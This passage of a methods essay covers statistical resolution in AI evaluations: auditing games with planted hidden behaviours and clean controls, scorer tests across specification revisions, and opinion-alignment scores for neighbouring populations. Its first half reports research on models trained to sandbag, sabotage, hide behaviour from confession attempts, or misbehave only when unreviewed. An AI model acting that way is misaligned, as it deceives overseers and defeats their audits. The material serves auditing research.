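where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(30%) is −0.52. An auditor with 80% hits and 30% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. If it were shown one altered model and one clean one, it would find stronger evidence against the altered model about 83% of the time.

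A more cautious auditor can have a much lower hit rate and the same sensitivity. If this auditor raised its threshold until it flagged only 5% of clean models, its hit rate would fall to 39%, but d′ would still be 1.37. An auditor with 80% hits and 80% false alarms has a d′ of zero. The 2.8 in the sample-size formula is the d′ of a test with 80% hits and 2.5% false alarms in the direction of interest.

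A small game gives only a rough estimate of d′. If the auditor catches eight of ten altered models and wrongly flags three of ten clean ones, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.2 to 2.6. With 100 models of each kind, at the same rates, it would run from about 1.0 to 1.8.

### Games that included clean models

The original game had no clean models either. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean models in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The team that built the models gave some of the clean ones odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three clean ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that their games involved too few models to estimate detection rates.

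Anthropic's auditors did better in a similar game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this one time in 32, so the result is encouraging, but a test of five models leaves a wide range of possible error rates.

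The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations. All five models, including the two benign ones, came from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaved more than the public one. All three saboteurs would have stood out if their scores had been compared with the public version's, but so would both benign models. With only the public version as a control, the agent's scores would have seemed far better at distinguishing saboteurs from benign models than they were.

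Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured false alarms on an unmodified Llama. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 50 answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. When a system prompt forbade the audited model to deny having a goal, Sonnet described the planted behaviour exactly in 62% of trials with 50 answers from AuditBench models. But it also reported a hidden behaviour in 92% of trials on the unmodified Llama. With two gentler prompts, the false-alarm rates were 51% and 47%.

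Most of the false reports described a vague goal of maximising user engagement, which Llama had made up under pressure. The 62% and 92% rates can't be used together to calculate d′, because a hit required Sonnet to name the right behaviour, while naming any behaviour counted as a false alarm. For a fair comparison, a tester would also score reports on the clean model against each planted behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues did something similar for confessions. They trained a copy of Llama on the answers of a model with no planted behaviour, then counted how often the copy seemed to confess to each of the 14 behaviours. The rate never exceeded 1.5% for 12 of them, but it reached 16.5% for emotional attachment and self-promotion. A report of either of those two is therefore weaker evidence that the behaviour was planted than a report of one of the other 12.

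The largest game with clean models involved medical prediction programs instead of chatbots. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made three flawed copies of each. They added each flaw directly to the model's output, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor, so each copy otherwise matched its clean original. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could only query the model for predictions. Its instructions described the three kinds of flaw but didn't mention that anyone had planted them.

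GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to 24 observations, and the 95% interval for the hit rate is 80% to 99%. But GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Many of its reports described real irregularities that were too small to pass Liu and Yang's check.

The check makes the audit much better at telling flawed models from clean ones. In 68 runs on flawed models, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. In runs on clean models, the first problem passed the check only six times. A reader who raised an alarm only when the first problem passed would therefore have a hit rate of at least 94% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. This figure is rough because it comes from only eight clean models and a rule chosen after seeing the results.

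The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the weakest of the eight reversals. The reversed risk factor had a log-odds effect of 0.29 in the clean model, while the other seven had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. The smallest effect whose reversal the auditor can detect may lie between 0.29 and 0.44, but Liu and Yang would have needed several flaws of each size, rather than one missed flaw, to establish this.

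### Whether there is a behaviour to find

An auditor may also fail because the planted model barely shows the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked for this before using AuditBench, as they reported in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B and were trained on transcripts and with KTO. To meet the criteria they had set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

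Seven of the 13 models passed Kane's test. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves and favour Russia. An auditor that found the planted behaviour in all seven that passed and in none of the others would score 54%. This limit doesn't apply directly to the AuditBench success rates, which come from Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every Llama model showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did, but this is a less demanding test than Kane's.

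A model can also fail the screen because the original already behaves in much the same way. Many chatbots flatter their users, so an auditor that guesses "flattery" may be right about a planted model without detecting any change. On Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone. Both behaviours failed the screen on Qwen. Without audits of the original Llama, it is unclear how much of the agent's success on Llama came from detecting the planted change.

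The screen may have missed some planted behaviours, either because the prompts were poor triggers or because the model that judged the replies overlooked behaviours meant to be subtle, such as favouring Russia. Discarding models that fail the screen also removes the hardest cases, which are the most useful for measuring resolution. A tester should report these models separately, as ones whose behaviour fell below a stated strength.

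Kane and colleagues then tested an audit method on the seven models that passed. They fine-tuned a small fraction of each model's adjustable weights on examples of a related bad behaviour, reasoning that a model with the tendency already would learn it faster. All seven learned faster than the original Qwen. But the original is not a matched control, because it had none of the AuditBench training. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not established the method's error rates.

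Their other experiment had proper controls. They trained five pairs of models on the same users' messages. In each pair, the altered model misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies, and the control never misbehaved. The researchers used ten attacks per pair to try to make the models reveal the behaviour, such as starting a confession for the model to finish. The altered models and the controls appeared to reveal it at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, every apparent confession from an altered model would have looked like a successful detection. The fine-tuning method, by contrast, told the two models apart in all five pairs.

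### An audit built from minimal contrasts

None of these studies both varied the strength of a behaviour systematically and included matched controls. An audit that did both could measure an auditor's resolution. For each of many behaviours, the tester would train copies of a model at several doses, as in Kaplan's medical-advice series. The control would go through the same planting process, including the training against confession, but with harmless content in place of the behaviour. Before the audit, the tester would measure how strongly each copy shows the behaviour, using prompts that the auditors never see.

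Auditors would then receive the models one at a time under random labels, without knowing how many were altered. For each model, they would estimate the probability that it has a planted behaviour and briefly describe that behaviour. Probabilities let the tester calculate hits and false alarms at several thresholds, so an auditor who is cautious about reporting a behaviour isn't mistaken for one who is poor at detecting it. To score the descriptions, the tester would compare the report on each control with the behaviour planted in its partner. If auditors report flattery in the control as often as in the altered model, they have not detected the planted flattery.

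Suppose a tester did this with 40 behaviours, and the auditors raised alarms on four of the 40 controls, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows possible results for the altered models. The last column shows what the auditors' hit rate would be if they raised their threshold until only 5% of controls set off an alarm.

| Dose | Altered models flagged | d′ | 95% interval | Hits at 5% false alarms |
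|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 of 40 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 1.0 | 8% |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 36% |
| 100% | 36 of 40 | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 | 82% |

At the lowest dose, the auditors flag 15% of altered models, barely more than the 10% of controls. At the middle dose they can tell the two apart, but unreliably. If the standard is 80% hits at 5% false alarms, which requires a d′ of about 2.5, their resolution lies between the 50% and 100% doses. Testing only at full dose, where they flag 90% of altered models, would not have shown this.

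Such an audit would take 160 models, nearly three times as many as AuditBench has. Researchers could improve the existing benchmark with much less work. They could run the same agent 16 times per tool on the original Llama, playing PRISM-4, and score the agent's ten guesses against each of the 14 behaviours. This would show how often each tool leads the agent to report a behaviour that nobody planted. It would not replace matched controls, because it could not separate the planted behaviour from other effects of the training.

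## Telling apart two versions of a specification

Developers also need to compare two versions of a specification. Suppose a company's specification requires its model to criticise a user's plan when asked. The company rewrites the clause so that the model must point out serious flaws even when nobody asks. It then needs to know whether a scorer given the new text marks the same answers differently, and whether the evaluation can tell models trained on the new text from models trained on the old one.

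A scorer may apply the new clause correctly even though training on it barely changed the model. Or the training may work, but the evaluation shows no difference because the scorer overlooks the clause in a long document. Testing the scorer requires no training, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Scoring the same answers under both texts

For the scorer test, the tester keeps a set of answers fixed and changes only the specification the scorer reads. Some answers should be acceptable under one version but not the other, such as a reply that praises a plan and ignores a serious flaw the user didn't ask about. Others should get the same verdict under both versions, such as praise for a sound plan. The scorer marks every answer twice under the old version, once under a rewording of the old version that keeps its meaning, and once under the new version. The repeat measures the scorer's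 inconsistency, and the rewording shows how much its verdicts depend on phrasing.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a similar test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They had language models judge records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then changed the policy but not the records. In one experiment, they reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewording kept its meaning. In another, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

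| Judge | Verdicts that change when the same prompt is rerun | Further changes from rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues found that the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe. This suggests that the judges respond more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the responses are comparable. But the lenient policy was a large change. A revised clause that affects only 2% of the answers can change at most 2% of the verdicts, which is less than rewording alone changed for three of the five judges.

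The judges were especially sensitive to layout. Moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, beyond the changes expected from rerunning it. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of those would have changed on a rerun anyway. A tester should therefore remove dates and version numbers from both texts. The results also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording of one policy and the most sensitive to rewording of another, so a scorer needs testing on the specification it will use.

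### How irrelevant items dilute the difference

Only scenarios where the two versions require different behavior provide information about the change. Suppose the new clause matters in 2% of an evaluation's items, and on those items a model trained on the old text does what the clause requires 35% of the time, while a model trained on the new text does so 65% of the time.

If the tester uses only items where the clause matters, the gap is 30 percentage points. The variance of the item differences is 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.455, and the sample-size formula gives about 40 items. In the general mix, the same change moves the average by only 0.6 points. If the models also disagree at random on 10% of the other items, the variance is about 0.109 and the formula gives roughly 24,000 items. The clause would matter in about 480 of those, twelve times as many as the targeted test uses. The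 general mix requires more of them because the other items add noise.

| Disagreement on the other items | Clause matters in 1% of items | In 2% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,700 | 2,400 | 470 |
| 10% | 91,000 | 24,000 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 177,000 | 45,000 | 2,000 |

These figures assume 80% power at the 5% level, one reply per model to each item, and a scorer that makes no errors. They also assume that the items are independent, the two models' replies to a relevant item are independent of each other, and the models are equally good on the remaining items. An exact test, which is safer with so few disagreements, would need about 50 targeted items instead of 40. The calculation compares two finished models, so it doesn't establish that the clause caused the difference.

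The assumption about the remaining items is the easiest to violate. If retraining made the model 0.6 points worse on everything else, the overall average would barely change, and the general test would not detect the clause's effect, no matter how many items the test had.

A tester who already has a general set can avoid most of the dilution by labelling the items where the clause matters and analysing only those. A random sample of 2,000 items would contain about 40 of them, which are as good as 40 newly written ones. The tester has to base the labels on the two texts and finish labelling before anyone sees the results, because picking items by their results would inflate the gap.

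A relevant item can still be uninformative if the models already do what the clause requires. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions (another name for such specifications). Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good, started near the maximum and barely changed under any constitution, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most.

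### Selecting scenarios by disagreement among models

One way to find useful scenarios is to look for those on which existing models disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had language models write a user request that set the two values against each other. They then added versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. Removing failed attempts left over 410,000 scenarios.

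Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed the twelve answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the results for the two values. They kept scenarios with a standard deviation of at least 1.5, so at least two models were three or more points apart in each. They also removed near-duplicates, favouring scenarios with more disagreement, which left 43,960 scenarios.

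This procedure selects scenarios on which those twelve models disagree, whatever the reason. Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement points to problems in the specification, because models trained on a clear one should behave alike. To test this, they had three language models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

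The association is real, but in another 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios, some of the five answers passed and others failed. If the checkers were right, the specification allowed an acceptable answer in those cases and some models didn't give it. The checkers were not very consistent with each other. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the 5,000 answers as problematic or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5% of them given the same text.

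Models can also disagree when their specifications are the same or nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues collected 9,245 scenarios on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed. On biological topics, they attribute the differences mainly to an extra safety filter on Opus, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They acknowledge that training data and methods may contribute to the disagreements along with gaps in the specification.

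Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, add that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec any given model was trained on. They also point out that looking for disagreement between models misses a contradiction that every model resolves in the same way. Selecting scenarios by disagreement would likewise discard one that all current models answer alike, even if a revised clause now requires a different answer. That scenario could be one of the best for comparing two versions of a text.

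Selecting scenarios from the texts is more direct. Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and had a language model look for situations in which two rules of equal authority could not both be satisfied. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code to run. The method reported 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five of them.

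A tester could adapt this method by pairing each old rule with its replacement and asking for a situation in which no answer satisfies both. However, this would miss a rule that only became more permissive, because an answer that satisfied the old version would still satisfy the new one. The tester should therefore also ask for answers that one version accepts and the other rejects. People would have to check the results, since most of the conflicts that Xie and colleagues' method reported did not hold up.

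### Five wordings of one constitution

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, tested whether the wording of a constitution affects models' scores. The language models judge one another. Two models answer a scenario, and a third reads the constitution and decides which answer fits it better, without being told which models wrote them. The models being judged never see the constitution. EigenBench combines many of these decisions, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves, and reports the results as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

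For the wording test, five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. Chang and colleagues then rated the five models under each constitution. The ratings barely depended on the wording. Even for the model whose rating varied most, the standard deviation across the five versions was 16 points, so its highest and lowest ratings were roughly 30 to 50 points apart.

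This stability could mean that the evaluation is robust, because five statements of the same principles should give similar ratings. But judges who paid little attention to the details of the text would produce the same result. The judges evidently do respond to large differences. When Chang and colleagues used a constitution about being loving, training a Llama model on it raised the model's rating from 1426 to 1573. As a rough guide, if ten principles contributed equally to this 147-point gain, each would account for about 15 points, which is close to the variation from rewording.

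The researchers could test whether the evaluation is robust or insensitive by changing the substance of one principle, for example by removing the preference for established custom. They would keep the same answers and judges, use scenarios where custom matters, and compare the effect with that of the five rewordings. If the substantive change shifted the judges' decisions clearly more than rewording did, the evaluation would be robust. If it didn't, and there were enough decisions to detect a shift, the evaluation would be insensitive to changes of that size. Repeating the test with two, five and all ten principles changed would show how large a change the evaluation can detect.

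The test should count individual decisions as well as ratings. Elo ratings only compare the models with one another, so they would not change if a new clause made every answer look equally worse. The ratings also average over many irrelevant scenarios. Most scenarios came from a general discussion forum, and judges using a constitution about deep ecology declared many ties because few scenarios were relevant to it.

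### Training models on both versions

To find out whether an evaluation can separate models trained on the two texts, the tester has to train such models. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful. For each of four ethical constitutions, they had a second model criticise and revise draft answers using that constitution, then used the revised answers as training data. The starting prompts and the number of examples were the same for all four. The researchers then tested the models on general safety and on statements written to separate the four outlooks, such as statements about whether rules should hold even when breaking them would do less harm. The models tended to show the outlook of their own constitution.

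Those constitutions differ almost throughout. When two versions are nearly identical, few training prompts involve the difference, just as few test prompts do. If the clause matters for 2% of 1,000 training prompts, only about 20 answers will reflect it. For the other 980 prompts, the tester can give both models identical answers, so the training data differ only where the clause applies. If the trained models don't differ, the tester should raise the share of relevant prompts before concluding that the evaluation is at fault.

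The experiment needs several training runs on each of three texts (the old text, the new text and a reworded old text), because chance variation between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the clause. If scores on the targeted items vary between runs on the same text with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 30-point effect would take three or four runs per version, and detecting a 10-point effect about 17.

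Every model should answer the targeted items, some items on the same subject where both texts require the same behaviour, and a general set. If the models differed only on the targeted items, that would suggest they learned the clause. A similar difference on the same-subject items would suggest that training had changed something broader.

The scorer must also apply the same standard to every model. If it scores each model only on compliance with that model's version of the specification, two models might both score 90% while behaving quite differently. Scoring every model against both versions avoids this.

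### Scoring every model against every constitution

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) applied such a design to 11 constitutions, including goodness, humour, sarcasm and deliberate misalignment. It used copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different constitution, and scored every copy against all 11 with EigenBench. On average, training raised a model's rating on its own constitution by 156 points. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, probably because the original model already behaved as the goodness constitution describes.

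A high score on a constitution did not reliably identify the model trained on it. On the misalignment constitution, the sarcasm model gained 140 points and the misalignment model gained 115. With only one trained copy per constitution, the 25-point gap may be due to the particular training runs, but the sarcasm model still scored high on a text it had never been trained on. Conversely, the goodness model gained little on its own constitution but ranked above all the other trained copies, because they had all lost points.

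A tester trying to work out which version a model was trained on should compare the model's scores on several texts. The score on a single text can mislead even when the constitutions are as different as one for sarcasm and one for misalignment, and two versions of one specification would usually be much more alike.

The study also shows that putting the text in a prompt cannot replace training. The original model gained 223 points on the mathematical constitution when trained on it, but lost 26 when given the constitution in its system prompt instead. The link between sarcasm and misalignment also disappeared in the prompted models.

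### Experiments that change a single clause

No published experiment appears to have trained models on two specifications that differ in the substance of one clause. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained four models on 12 nearly identical constitutions, all of which included an instruction to avoid large gambles with the model's own resources. Some pairs differed only in whether they included a list of values calculated from a formula elsewhere in the text. On average, adding such values had mixed effects across the four models. But the list did not change which gambles the model should accept, so these pairs test the effect of added explanation rather than a new requirement.

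The reworded version is necessary because a tester who changes a clause's content and style together cannot tell which one changed the model's behavior. In another comparison from the same study, Dhoot and colleagues wrote each constitution both as procedures ("when a decision touches my resources, I start by...") and as statements of character ("I am risk-averse"). Both described the same preference, but all four models made the intended choice more often after training on the statements of character.

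In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) changed a single clause in the prompt to reverse one priority, such as privacy over autonomy, and kept the user's request the same. They used these reversals to study models' internal activations. Reversing a priority is a much larger change than most revisions to a specification.

In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) replaced programming instructions one at a time with neutral filler of the same length, then used a program to check whether the model's code still did what the missing instruction had required. Deleting the instruction instead gave results that agreed with the filler method no better than chance, although Zhu compared the two on only ten instructions. Zhu's method treats any effect within 20 percentage points as zero, so it would be too coarse to detect the effects of many small revisions.

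### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

Real revisions often change many things at once. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of its detailed style guidance.

If a scorer marks the same answers differently under the old and new documents, the cause could be the new requirements or the new layout. A third document, with the old requirements under the new headings, could separate the two. Comparing it with the old document would show the effect of layout, and comparing it with the new one would show the effect of content. Items targeting the retired style guidance would be answers that broke the old style rules but are otherwise good.

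Outsiders can run this scorer test because both texts are public. The trained-model test is much harder for them. They could train open models on each text, but the results might not apply to OpenAI's own training. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after the revision would not isolate the revision's effect, since new models differ from old ones in many other ways.

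## Telling apart similar human populations

Suppose a developer wants a model that reflects the views of Swedes. A tester gives the model questions from a survey that Swedes have answered, then scores how closely its answers match theirs.

### Two kinds of alignment score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared whole distributions of answers. They took 1,498 questions from surveys of Americans and recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option. They then calculated the *Wasserstein distance* between the model's distribution and a group's, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps along the scale counts twice as much as moving them by one. For a question with *N* options,

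distribution score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (*N* − 1)

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, started from individual people. They asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most common answer. If a person chose option *p* and the model chose option *m* on a scale with *R* options,

individual score = 1 − |*p* − *m*| / *R*

They averaged this over all the questions and then over everyone in the group.

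The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose that on a five-point question, 40% of a population choose 1, 20% choose 3 and 40% choose 5. One model always answers 3, and another gives each answer as often as the population does.

| Model | Individual score | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Answers in the same proportions as the population | 0.62 | 1.00 |

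The model that always answers 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, while the matched model is often four steps from the answer of the person it is compared with. A model gets the highest individual score by always giving the population's median answer, even if few people hold that view. Keeping only the matched model's most common answer would lower its individual score further, to 0.60.

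Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 usually put over 99% of its probability on one option, so it could match a group's most common opinion while missing the disagreement within the group. Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model (4.7 in their main text, 4.6 in their appendix) tended to answer near the middle of the scale. Both were among the three models with the highest individual scores of the ten they tested.

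### A neighbour and two reference values

A model can score well with Swedes without representing Swedes in particular. For a minimal contrast, the tester also scores the same answers against a close neighbour, such as Norwegians. Real populations usually differ in several ways, but the tester can remove some of the differences by reweighting respondents so that both groups have the same mix of ages, incomes and so on. When Wightman and colleagues did this for 30 countries, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

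Comparing two random halves of the same population helps the tester interpret the model's scores, because it shows how much distance sampling alone produces. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) split 85 people in half 2,000 times. The average distance between the halves was 0.05 on a scale measuring belief in a just world and 0.03 on one measuring racial preference. Simulated respondents, produced with about 250 combinations of model and settings, were on average 0.19 and 0.07 from the real ones on the same scales.

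The other comparison is between the neighbour and the intended population. If Norwegians' answers score 0.95 against Swedes' and the model's score 0.90, the model is a worse substitute for Swedes than Norwegians are. Santurkar and colleagues similarly found that all 60 US demographic groups they examined were closer to the country's general public than any of their nine models was. The groups had a slight advantage because their members are part of the general public.

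The reference samples should be as large as the samples used to score the model. *Plausible but Not Valid* estimated that a perfect model could score about 0.83 on its combined measure, but it used 53 held-out people for this estimate and 100 in each simulated sample. The floor also varies between datasets. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), resampled human answers were 0.031 from the originals, and a uniform guess was 0.178 away. The corresponding figures in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) were about 0.1 and 0.2. A distance of 0.1 is therefore about halfway between guessing and the floor on the first dataset, but about as good as possible on the second.

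For models that simulate individuals, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds a simpler baseline that uses data from other respondents to predict a person's answers from their country alone, or from their country and other demographic details. If a simulated respondent is no more accurate than the country-only baseline, the result gives no evidence that the model captures how people within a country differ.

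### Sampling error and misfit

Suppose 52% of one population and 48% of another answer yes to a question. A model matches one of them perfectly, and the tester has to work out which. The natural rule is to choose the first population if more than half of the model's replies are yes. With *n* replies, the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*. To be wrong only 5% of the time, whichever population the model matches, the tester needs the two percentage points between the true rate and 50% to equal 1.645 standard errors. This takes (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.02)², or about 1,700 replies. If the populations differ by four points on each of ten questions, about 170 replies per question are enough.

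The calculation assumes that the tester knows the two populations' rates exactly. If the rates come from surveys of 1,000 people in each population, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, and the surveys would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. Collecting more replies from the model would not reduce the error from surveying too few people.

Extra replies cannot correct a *systematic misfit* either. Suppose the developer intended the model to represent a population in which 52% say yes, but the model says yes only 42% of the time. The model is 10 points from the intended population and six from the neighbouring 48% population, so the rule picks the neighbour, and extra replies only make that wrong choice more certain.

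| Replies | Wrong choice, perfectly matched model | Wrong choice, model 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 95% |
| 1,700 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If the model were 10 points too high, the rule would choose the 52% population whether the model was meant for that population or the 48% one, because the error determines the choice.

A misfit of this size is realistic. On a yes-or-no question, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 is a gap of 10 percentage points. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data, and these models were on average 0.094 to 0.106 from the groups they were supposed to represent. Models that were only prompted were at least 0.138 away.

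Using more questions can help if the direction of the misfit is random on each question. Suppose the populations differ by four points on every question, and the model is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low on each. Each question then favours the right population by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes (1.645 × 10 / 2)², or about 68 questions, even with unlimited replies to each.

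A model's answers often differ from a population's in the same direction across many questions. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. If one of two neighbouring populations is slightly more liberal, such a model may look closer to that population on many questions, regardless of which one the developer meant it to match.

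### Thirty European countries

Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' average individual scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but the pattern across groups was similar for the different models. Scores tended to be higher for richer and more educated people, and for Scandinavian and central European countries. Sweden had the highest average score across the models and Bulgaria the lowest, a difference of 0.09.

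Since the models share this pattern, an ordinary model would probably also score higher with Swedes than with Bulgarians. A higher score with Swedes is therefore weak evidence that a developer has built a Swedish model. A tester should check whether the advantage for Swedes is larger than it is in models that nobody adapted to Sweden.

Countries next to each other in the ranking are harder to tell apart. The 30 countries' scores span 0.09, so adjacent ones differ by only 0.003 on average. Judging from the study's overall confidence intervals, sampling about 1,500 people leaves an uncertainty of roughly ±0.003 in a single country's score, about as large as that gap.

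Inconsistency in the models' answers adds much more uncertainty to the overall scores than the sampling of people does. Counting only the sampling of people, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 was 0.608 to 0.609. It widened to 0.594 to 0.650 when Wightman and colleagues also resampled the model's 20 answers to each question, which sometimes changed the most common answer or removed a question. The differences between groups remained stable because a changed answer tends to move a model's scores with many groups together. Comparing a model's scores with two populations is therefore safer than interpreting either score alone.

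The researchers also calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chooses the middle of the scale. It has no opinions, so it scores higher with some groups only because their answers are less extreme. This difference in answering style did not explain the main patterns, but it may have contributed to some of them. A tester comparing two neighbours should run the same check, since the gap between them may be small enough for answering style alone to produce it.

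### Argentina, Chile and Uruguay

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses the distribution score to compare eight models with 66 countries and regions on 144 questions. It also scores the countries against one another and against the average of all the countries' answers. That average was closer to most countries than DeepSeek-R1 was, and three of the other models were no closer than the average to any country.

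DeepSeek-R1 matched its six closest countries about equally well, even though some of those countries were less alike than others. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model reflects an average view across countries. Two populations can disagree and still get equal scores. For example, a model that answers yes 50% of the time is equally far from a population where 40% answer yes and one where 60% do.

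Their results for three Spanish-speaking countries show why a score for one population should be compared with scores for similar ones. When the prompt was in English and named no country, all eight models scored higher with Chile (0.881 on average) than with Argentina (0.860) or Uruguay (0.863). Telling the models to answer as Uruguayans raised their average score with Uruguay to 0.868, but this was still lower than their score with Chile without such an instruction, apparently because Chile's opinions are easier for these models to match.

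Switching the prompt to Spanish without naming a country raised the average score with Uruguay by only 0.001, while switching to Chinese raised the score with China by 0.024. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may lead models towards the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. For models told to answer as a Uruguayan, the paper's tables report scores only against Uruguay. Scoring the same answers against Chile and Argentina would show whether the instruction moved the models towards Uruguay in particular or towards the whole region.

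### Comparing differences instead of levels

If a model can answer as either population, the tester can have it answer as each, then compare the difference between the two sets of answers with the difference between the real populations. This cancels any misfit that affects both equally. In the earlier example, a model whose answers give 42% for one population and 38% for the other is wrong about both but right about the four-point gap.

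Suh and colleagues ran a related test on education levels. Among real people, opinions differed more between distant levels than between adjacent ones. A fine-tuned Llama model reproduced this pattern, even though its training data covered only two of the six levels. Before fine-tuning, the model did not reproduce it, so naming a group in the prompt did not make the model represent that group.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas et al., 2026) tested predictions about two similar populations, residents of Baltimore City and of surrounding Baltimore County. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 real residents and had it answer 22 new questions as each resident. They registered the predictions before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

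The model's average answers were sometimes far off. On a scale from 0 to 1, it predicted 0.30 for a question about how often people walk, and the real average was 0.67. But it was good at predicting which questions city and county residents would answer differently, and in which direction. Its predicted differences had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual differences in a random half of the real respondents. The correlation between two halves of the real respondents was 0.88, so the model did almost as well as a second survey of that size.

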